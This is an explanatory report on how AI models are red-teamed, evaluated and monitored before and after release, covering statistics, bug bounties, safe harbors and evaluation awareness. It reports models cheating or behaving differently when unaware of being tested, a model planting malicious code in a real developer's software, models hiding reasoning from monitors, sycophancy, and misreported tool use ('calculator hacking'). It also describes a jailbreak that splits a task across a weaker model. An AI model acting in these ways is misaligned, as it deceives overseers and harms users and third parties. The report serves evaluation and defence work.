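After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 1%. A model that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives almost the same number, 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%. With 1,500 trials and no failures, the bound falls to 0.2%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

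Even a failure rate of 0.2% may be too high for a popular product. If users sent a model a million requests of the tested kind every day, it could fail on 2,000 of them. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The number of trials an evaluator can run depends on the length of the access window. Suppose each trial takes half an hour and the developer allows ten at once. Then 300 trials take 15 hours, while 1,500 take 75 hours, or just over three days of continuous running. That leaves no time to fix a broken test and start again. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it capped outside evaluators' usage, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers.

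The formula also requires independent trials. An evaluator who asks 30 questions ten times each has 300 answers, but a model that handles a question safely once will often do so every time. In the extreme case where all ten answers to each question agree, the evaluator has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Unrepresentative prompts are a more serious problem, because the bound applies only to the kind of prompts the evaluator sampled. If 2% of real requests are in a language the evaluator didn't test, and the model gives dangerous help with half of those but handles all other requests safely, its overall failure rate is 1%. Yet it would pass 1,500 trials in the tested languages without a failure, and running more trials in those languages wouldn't reveal the problem. The calculated bound of 0.2% would be correct only for the tested languages, not for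 the product as a whole.

Even a representative sample of requests isn't enough to test for deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps rewording a request until one version works. Evaluators need to know how much effort it takes to get dangerous help, and they can't infer this from a low average failure rate.

Skilled attempts to draw out harmful answers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur considers a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass 59% of the time, and one with half that rate would pass 77% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes them. If a team of testers could draw dangerous help from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, their failure would reduce the odds that a model was dangerous to a ninth of what they were before. Kaur calculates that it would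 take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence for the lower of the two harm rates over the higher.

The 90% and 10% are illustrative. To estimate real figures, a team would have to practice on models whose abilities it already knew. Without that practice, a failed attack may show only that the team lacked skill. The team could do much of this work before receiving the new checkpoint, which is another reason to fund evaluators between launches.

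### Testing with and without safeguards

Evaluators can test a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies need to publish both results. A test without safeguards estimates the harm possible if someone steals the model or defeats its safeguards. A test with them shows how well they work against the attacks the evaluator tried.

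The two results lead to different decisions:

| Result without safeguards | Safeguards withstand attack | Safeguards often fail |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Hosting the model and publishing its weights are both probably safe | Release may be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | Hosting may be safe with restrictions, but publishing the weights is not | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

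Both tests can make a model look safer than it is. Testers given a model without safeguards may still fail to bring out its full ability, and testers who attack the safeguards cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet.

Removing the safeguards can be difficult because developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests during the same training that makes it useful, so there may be no finished version from before that step. In that case, they have to train a separate helpful-only version for the test. According to Bowen and colleagues, Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests.

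Such refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. Suppose a model that is meant to be unrestricted still refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80. It scores 40%, even though it solved half the tasks it attempted. If it could also do every task it refused, it would have scored 60% without the refusals. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately from failed attempts.

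Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show the difference between the two kinds of test. They have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, their shared model showed the strongest overall hacking ability of any Anthropic had released. Whether the public could use that ability depended on Fable's safeguards, so Anthropic paid outside testers to attack them.

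One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker AI model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. A test that used only one model would still have missed this approach.

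Another tester, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmless and harmful uses. The attacker got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the others. If the 100 harmful questions were independent, the formula above gives an upper bound of about 3% on the same attacker's success rate for similar questions. The formula does not work for Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests because human testers change each request based on the previous answer.

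OpenAI has also measured how much its systems could help a beginner by using a helpful-only model, which has its refusals removed so that testers can judge the advice itself. OpenAI says that for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts worked through dangerous scenarios they had designed. They judged how much the model's advice would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

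### What publication review can remove

Developers usually review an outside evaluator's work on an unreleased model before the public sees it. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR then approved the final text. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards. These reviews can correct mistakes and protect trade secrets, but they can also remove evidence that readers need to judge a conclusion.

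In one case, METR reviewed OpenAI's attempt to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible through fine-tuning. METR could recommend only changes that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the model's weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of biology laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA of four biology tests, so its result could determine whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so it corrected the test and reran all the models. It also added training data closer to ProtocolQA's questions, to make sure the model didn't score low merely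 because it hadn't been trained on similar ones.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR listed eight as implemented in its table. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, a call for clear criteria for deciding when a model is highly capable. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them.

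METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to the request for clear criteria. During the publication review, OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considered the draft confidential. METR removed it, disclosed the removal, and said that its conclusions had not changed.

Comparing drafts could help outsiders tell whether a developer had changed its criteria after seeing the results. METR did not accuse OpenAI of doing this. It suggested that developers publish their risk thresholds, or at least share them with outside reviewers, before each test begins. Readers could then check the result against the threshold without a confidential draft.

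This matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train away its refusals and run it without the developer's filters. The test without safeguards is therefore the best guide to what the public could do with the model. Testers also have to anticipate how users might improve it later. METR noted that its review did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up with more resources might retrain gpt-oss extensively and release the new weights. If that made the model dangerous, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies already in circulation.

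## Outside testing after launch: public access, legal protection and reporting of flaws

Once a developer releases a model, outside evaluators can test it without an invitation and usually publish their findings without the developer's approval. OpenAI, for example, does not require such approval, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But public testers get less access to the model than invited ones, and looking for the most serious dangers may break the developer's terms of service.

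### What release makes possible

Release greatly increases the number of testers. If each tester independently has a 2% chance of finding an obscure flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10% with five invited testers and 98% with 200 testers. The real gain is smaller because testers imitate each other. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then follow the same approach.

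A larger group of testers also tries things that the developer did not. Longpre and colleagues credit outside researchers with finding model weaknesses in languages with little training data. Other researchers found that customers could use a company's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training without detection. Anyone who doubts such a finding can send the same prompts to the same model, which outsiders can't do with a checkpoint that the developer never released.

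### What the developer still withholds

The public normally tests a model with its safeguards on, so when a request fails, a tester often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model refused, or the website cut off the answer. Suppose a hosted model gives no help with 90 of 100 dangerous requests, because the model refuses 50 and a separate filter stops another 40. A public tester would get help with 10 of the requests, but someone who stole the weights and ran them without the filter would get help with 50, even before trying to remove the model's refusals.

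OpenAI lets some invited evaluators read a model's raw reasoning but hides it from the public. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws and accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would therefore consider it a flaw if a public tester could read that reasoning.

Invited evaluators at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also get higher usage limits than customers. A tester whose account allows 1,000 requests a day would need 300 days to run 300,000 trials, which can show a failure rate below one in 100,000 if none of them fail. In that time, the company could retire the snapshot or change the model without notice.

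Brundage and colleagues consider tests of public products valuable but insufficient, partly because such tests can't show whether a company softened or withheld its own negative findings.

### Testing downloadable weights

When a model's weights are published, testers can examine its internals, run as many trials as their computers allow and keep the exact version indefinitely. No company can end their study by closing an account. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that most independent testing concentrated on OpenAI's models, which had many users, and Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run themselves.

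Developers cannot recall model weights once they are published. If testers find a flaw, the developer can only offer a corrected version, and an attacker will keep the old one. Delaying disclosure of the flaw therefore protects only people who update or who use a host that adds its own filter.

Open weights can still come with legal conditions. The license for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property. Results from an open model may also be weak evidence about a closed one that far more people use.

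### Accounts, contracts and computer-crime law

Anyone who uses a hosted model accepts the company's terms of service. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others banned jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These bans are aimed at criminals, but safety researchers use the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research.

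The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open. The company then added penalties for this kind of research to its terms, so the audit changed its behavior only by making further audits riskier.

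Automatic enforcement still catches legitimate users. In October 2026, people who used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to study how software works began reporting that they had lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. Some researchers who check what data their devices send to manufacturers moved to open-weight models. These users weren't testing the model itself, but safety testers send requests that look at least as suspicious.

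Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Both laws can also lead to criminal charges, and it is unclear how either applies to jailbreaking.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, asked the department how this policy applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a test for racial bias might not count as security research.

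There is stronger evidence that researchers have had accounts suspended than that they have been sued. To show the legal risk, Longpre and colleagues cited cases against computer security researchers and OpenAI's claim that the New York Times had hacked its model to gather evidence for a copyright suit. They based their account of how fear discourages research on informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so we can't tell from it how many others gave up.

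### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer good-faith researchers two safe harbors, one against lawsuits and one against account suspensions.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat the research as authorized and would not sue under either law. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the work, and if someone else sued the researcher, it would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would also offer an appeals process, restore wrongly closed accounts, and not reject a project because the findings might hurt it.

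In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, respect other users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Criminals could falsely claim to be researchers. In the paper's proposal, protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who broke the rules would gain nothing from the claim. This works for the legal promise, although a company can waive only its own claims, not criminal charges. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because the company has to decide whether to block a dangerous request before it knows who sent it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would reduce the company's influence, but researchers would again need someone's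 permission.

### Who has adopted it

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the limits of this protection were unclear. Anthropic and Meta had narrower policies for conventional security research and reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

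HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. Customers that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if others sue over authorized work. Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection afterwards. But companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research applies to new programs by default. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no AI developer that has adopted the new standard.

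By late 2026, no major developer appears to have made both of the promises proposed in 2024. Most large Western companies run bug bounties, but these cover a limited range of flaws. The table is based on OpenAI's announcement and the Future of Life Institute's evidence from June 2026.

| Program | Flaws it accepts | Highest reward | Rules on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information; no jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated |
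| OpenAI, biology | One jailbreak that works on five test questions | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Jailbreaks that work across many harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | $20,000 | Researcher chooses the date but should give notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $30,000 | After Meta has had reasonable time to investigate |
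| xAI | Conventional security flaws; no model behavior | $20,000 | After xAI closes the report |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public program found | None | None |

The two programs that pay for jailbreaks about biological weapons and similar dangers both require secrecy, so researchers who join them give up the freedom to publish they would normally have after a model's release. OpenAI's later biology bounty, which covers GPT-5.6, also requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says that outsiders can't see which reports OpenAI's safety program has accepted or why.

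OpenAI's public program also covers a common attack in which text on a web page hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that worked 20% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker whose page reached 1,000 agents would hijack about 200 of them.

### An audit by 495 hackers

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON security conference tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Several of the paper's authors worked for the institute or helped judge the reports.

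The organizers gave OLMo ambitious documentation so that participants would have plenty to disprove. A successful report had to describe a significant problem, support it with evidence and show that it contradicted the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not report only the trials in which the model failed.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed a single example of a known weakness rather than a systematic flaw. If a developer claims that its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, one harmful answer doesn't contradict the claim, because the developer already expects 5% to get through. But if 12 of 60 harmful requests on one subject get through, the claim is almost certainly wrong for that subject, because a filter that blocked 95% of them would let at least 12 through less than once in 10,000 such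 tests.

At first the judges paid only for systematic flaws, which frustrated participants, so they added $50 awards for interesting single examples and kept the $500 awards for systematic ones. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and the judges stopped paying for those after the first day. One security engineer, annoyed by both rules, learned to collect systematic evidence and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total payout.

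The reports also exposed a mistake in the test itself. OLMo ran with a separate filter called WildGuard, which was supposed to stop harmful exchanges. When the filter detected one, the event's software asked OLMo to answer again, with instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not have known about it. An outsider testing a commercial product is similarly unsure which component failed.

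The judges paid for reports that justified changing OLMo's documentation, so the direct result was a more accurate description of the model rather than a safer model. Although there were many testers, most attacked the content filter, which left OLMo's ordinary uses much less thoroughly tested.

### How to report a flaw

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally practices coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and giving it time to prepare a fix before publishing. Coordinated disclosure is harder with AI because models behave unpredictably and several companies' models may share the same weakness.

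*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had 7 to 53 questions, and only two forms asked whether the person reporting a flaw had published it or planned to. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, is their response. It builds on earlier proposals, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by some of the same researchers. That paper defines a flaw broadly, as any condition or behavior that allows a system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, and FLARE-AI uses the same definition. Another 2025 proposal, by Dai and colleagues, would collect reports from ordinary users of a released system, whose experiences developers can't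 fully anticipate.

A FLARE-AI report begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone exploit it on purpose?
3. Does it involve sexual images of children?

The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third is yes, the tool stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

A thorough report can fill up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, including the affected system, a description of the flaw and its effects. The optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs, supporting files, the policy it may violate and when the finder intends to publish. Developers asked to know the exact version and whether the finder used the website, the paid interface or another company's product, since they may need to fix each separately.

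The project's sample report describes how a researcher used ordinary paid access to extract part of the weights of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. But the report's field for the affected system names only GPT-3.5-Turbo, so an engineer who relied on that field might investigate the wrong model.

The finder can download the report and send it privately, or let FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose. These can include developers, flaw databases and coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies handle shared security flaws. The tool suggests recipients based on the finder's answers and keeps no copy by default.

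### Time to fix and flaws shared between companies

FLARE-AI records when a finder plans to publish but sets no deadline for a fix. The Future of Life Institute found few firm commitments from companies. Google promises to fix flaws in a "sensible timeframe", and the OpenAI and Anthropic jailbreak bounties give no timeframe. xAI usually resolved reports within about three weeks, but its program covers only conventional security.

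The usual 90 days of confidentiality for reported flaws may be too long for AI. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and its successor 69 days later, on November 9. A flaw reported on September 1 could have stayed secret until November 30, three weeks after the successor came out. A shorter period would inform users sooner but give the company less time to protect them.

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. Someone who finds one must complete a separate form for each company, and there is little evidence that companies pass such reports to their competitors. If the finder tells only one company, it may fix its model while the others remain exposed. Sending one report to everyone solves this problem but increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with two recipients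 and 33% with 20. The finder should therefore send full instructions only to developers who need them, and a shorter description to public databases.

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organizations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers used the tool to report real flaws they had found earlier. Their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. Several organizations have committed to receiving reports through the tool. The study did not measure whether more people report flaws or whether companies fix them faster. FLARE-AI does not oblige companies to respond to reports.

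### Too late, but hard to refuse

By the time public testers find a dangerous ability, criminals may have found it too. The developer of a hosted model can still protect future users, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

However, public testing can cover companies that do not cooperate. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, but the institute could still report their models' scores on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford. On the test of resistance to jailbreaks, Mistral's model scored 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for GPT-5.5 and for Alibaba's Qwen.

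The same results show what can go wrong without the developer's help. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias with three options per question, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00, although random guessing would score about 0.33. The grader accepts only exact matches, so Gemini probably gave its answers in the wrong format. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores, so the published figure seems to exclude BBQ. Mistral's average of 0.67 includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also well below chance. Without that score, Mistral would average about 0.8. A developer who saw the individual answers before publication could have pointed out such an error.

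Companies can also obstruct tests of hosted models by closing accounts, tightening their terms or offering a model only to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. They have no such control over people who have downloaded a model's weights, which cannot be recalled, so public testing of these models is the hardest to prevent.

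## Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use

A pre-release test can give a wrong idea of how a model will behave after launch, even if the testers had months to run it. The model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, or users may ask for things that no tester tried. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentioned both problems in its report on sabotage tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

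If models recognize tests, evaluators can make the tests look more like ordinary work, or measure how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. Adding more artificial scenarios helps little if the model recognizes those too. If testers have missed important uses, they need a sample of what people actually do with the model, because even realistic tests don't show how it handles requests they leave out.

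### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to check, unprompted, whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion. A model may identify tests reliably when asked, yet never check for them while it works.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The simplest way to measure test awareness is to have a second model search this reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any awareness that the tested model doesn't write down. When the UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) but disclosed its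 awareness more often (11%).

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript seems to come from a test. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another. They then calculated how often a model's answers rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and Opus 4.6 scored highest.

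Researchers with white-box access can look for test awareness in a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on these signals could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. But a model can contain this information without using it. Experiments described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggest that whether a model detects a test, represents that detection internally and acts on it can be partly independent of one another.

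In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to connect the model's internal signals to its behavior. An investigator examined those signals for each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

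Different measurements can give very different results on the same tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared three of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Material | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning discusses how others oversee or grade the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
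| Real conversations with a regenerated answer | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

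### What a figure of 96% implies

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes trends in the institute's pre-launch tests. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure does not show whether the model concluded that it was in a test, whether it behaved better as a result, or whether it has the same suspicion when it works for ordinary users.

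If a model suspects it is being tested in 480 of 500 runs, evaluators have little evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it behaved well in all 500, the 95% upper bound on its misbehavior rate would be 14% for the 20 runs without suspicion, compared with 0.6% for the other 480.

The size of the error depends on how much suspicion changes behavior. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of real conversations. It misbehaves at rate s when it suspects a test and at rate u when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise the same:

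rate in real use − rate in tests = (a − b)(u − s)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and never in real use. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 0.1% of the time when it does, the tests will show misbehavior in 0.14% of runs, about a seventh of the rate in real use. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, the tests will be accurate no matter how often it suspects one.

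Evaluators can't reliably estimate u and s by comparing finished runs in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also tempt the model more. They need to vary the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so tests with deliberate traps may make it look more honest than it is.

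Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported an effect in the same direction, with covert harmful behavior increasing when awareness of a test was removed and decreasing when it was added. But a model that thinks nothing is real may also behave worse. During a UK institute's cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by a real developer unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model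 reasons that the situation is a simulation.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute both found that newer models were less aggressive than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. Repeating an experiment like peralice's on many tasks could help settle the question. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 contains almost nothing about how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

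Written reasoning may also become a less useful guide. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and that OpenAI found its agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is reading it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access to detect awareness that models don't express.

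### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pre-release checks can fail even without evaluation awareness, as they did for OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the launch.

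OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once. One change rewarded the model for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before launch, the standard tests of ability and behavior generally had good results, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

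The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become fawning. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and the update had trained the model to earn that kind of approval. With more users, OpenAI would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattery. It needed a different measurement, such as how often the model endorsed a false belief or a bad plan.

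After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unwanted personality changes as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

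### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on what users asked the previous one, instead of guessing what they will ask. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehavior, and other AI models, acting as graders, count the known kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with those from the simulation.

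The researchers tried this on GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content and lying to the user about tool use. For comparison, they also made forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

Replay predicted the direction of large changes well. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Across all kinds of misbehavior with changes that large, Replay was right 84% of the time.

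Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of prohibited content. But overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a forecast of no change could produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others in every model.

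The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause of such large errors was that the replay software differed from the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their audit would have revealed it before that launch.

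Replay also makes tests harder to recognize. GPT-5.2 identified replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often (see the table above), but it was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model normally has to continue conversations that another model began, which might look less natural. Li and colleagues found that models consistently judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference. This difference matters most when evaluators use one company's conversations to test another company's model.

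A replay can miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. Developers still need adversarial tests for such failures. They also need graders that look for the right problem. Replaying ordinary conversations would probably have reproduced the GPT-4o update's flattery, but a person or an automated grader would still have had to notice it.

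### Replaying tasks that use tools

Agents are harder to replay because they edit files, run programs and contact other computers. If an unreleased model repeated this work on live systems, it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. They tried this method on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff.

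The imitation improved when this second model could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses and read from network services without changing anything. The researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, about the rate expected from guessing.

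### What outsiders can learn about use

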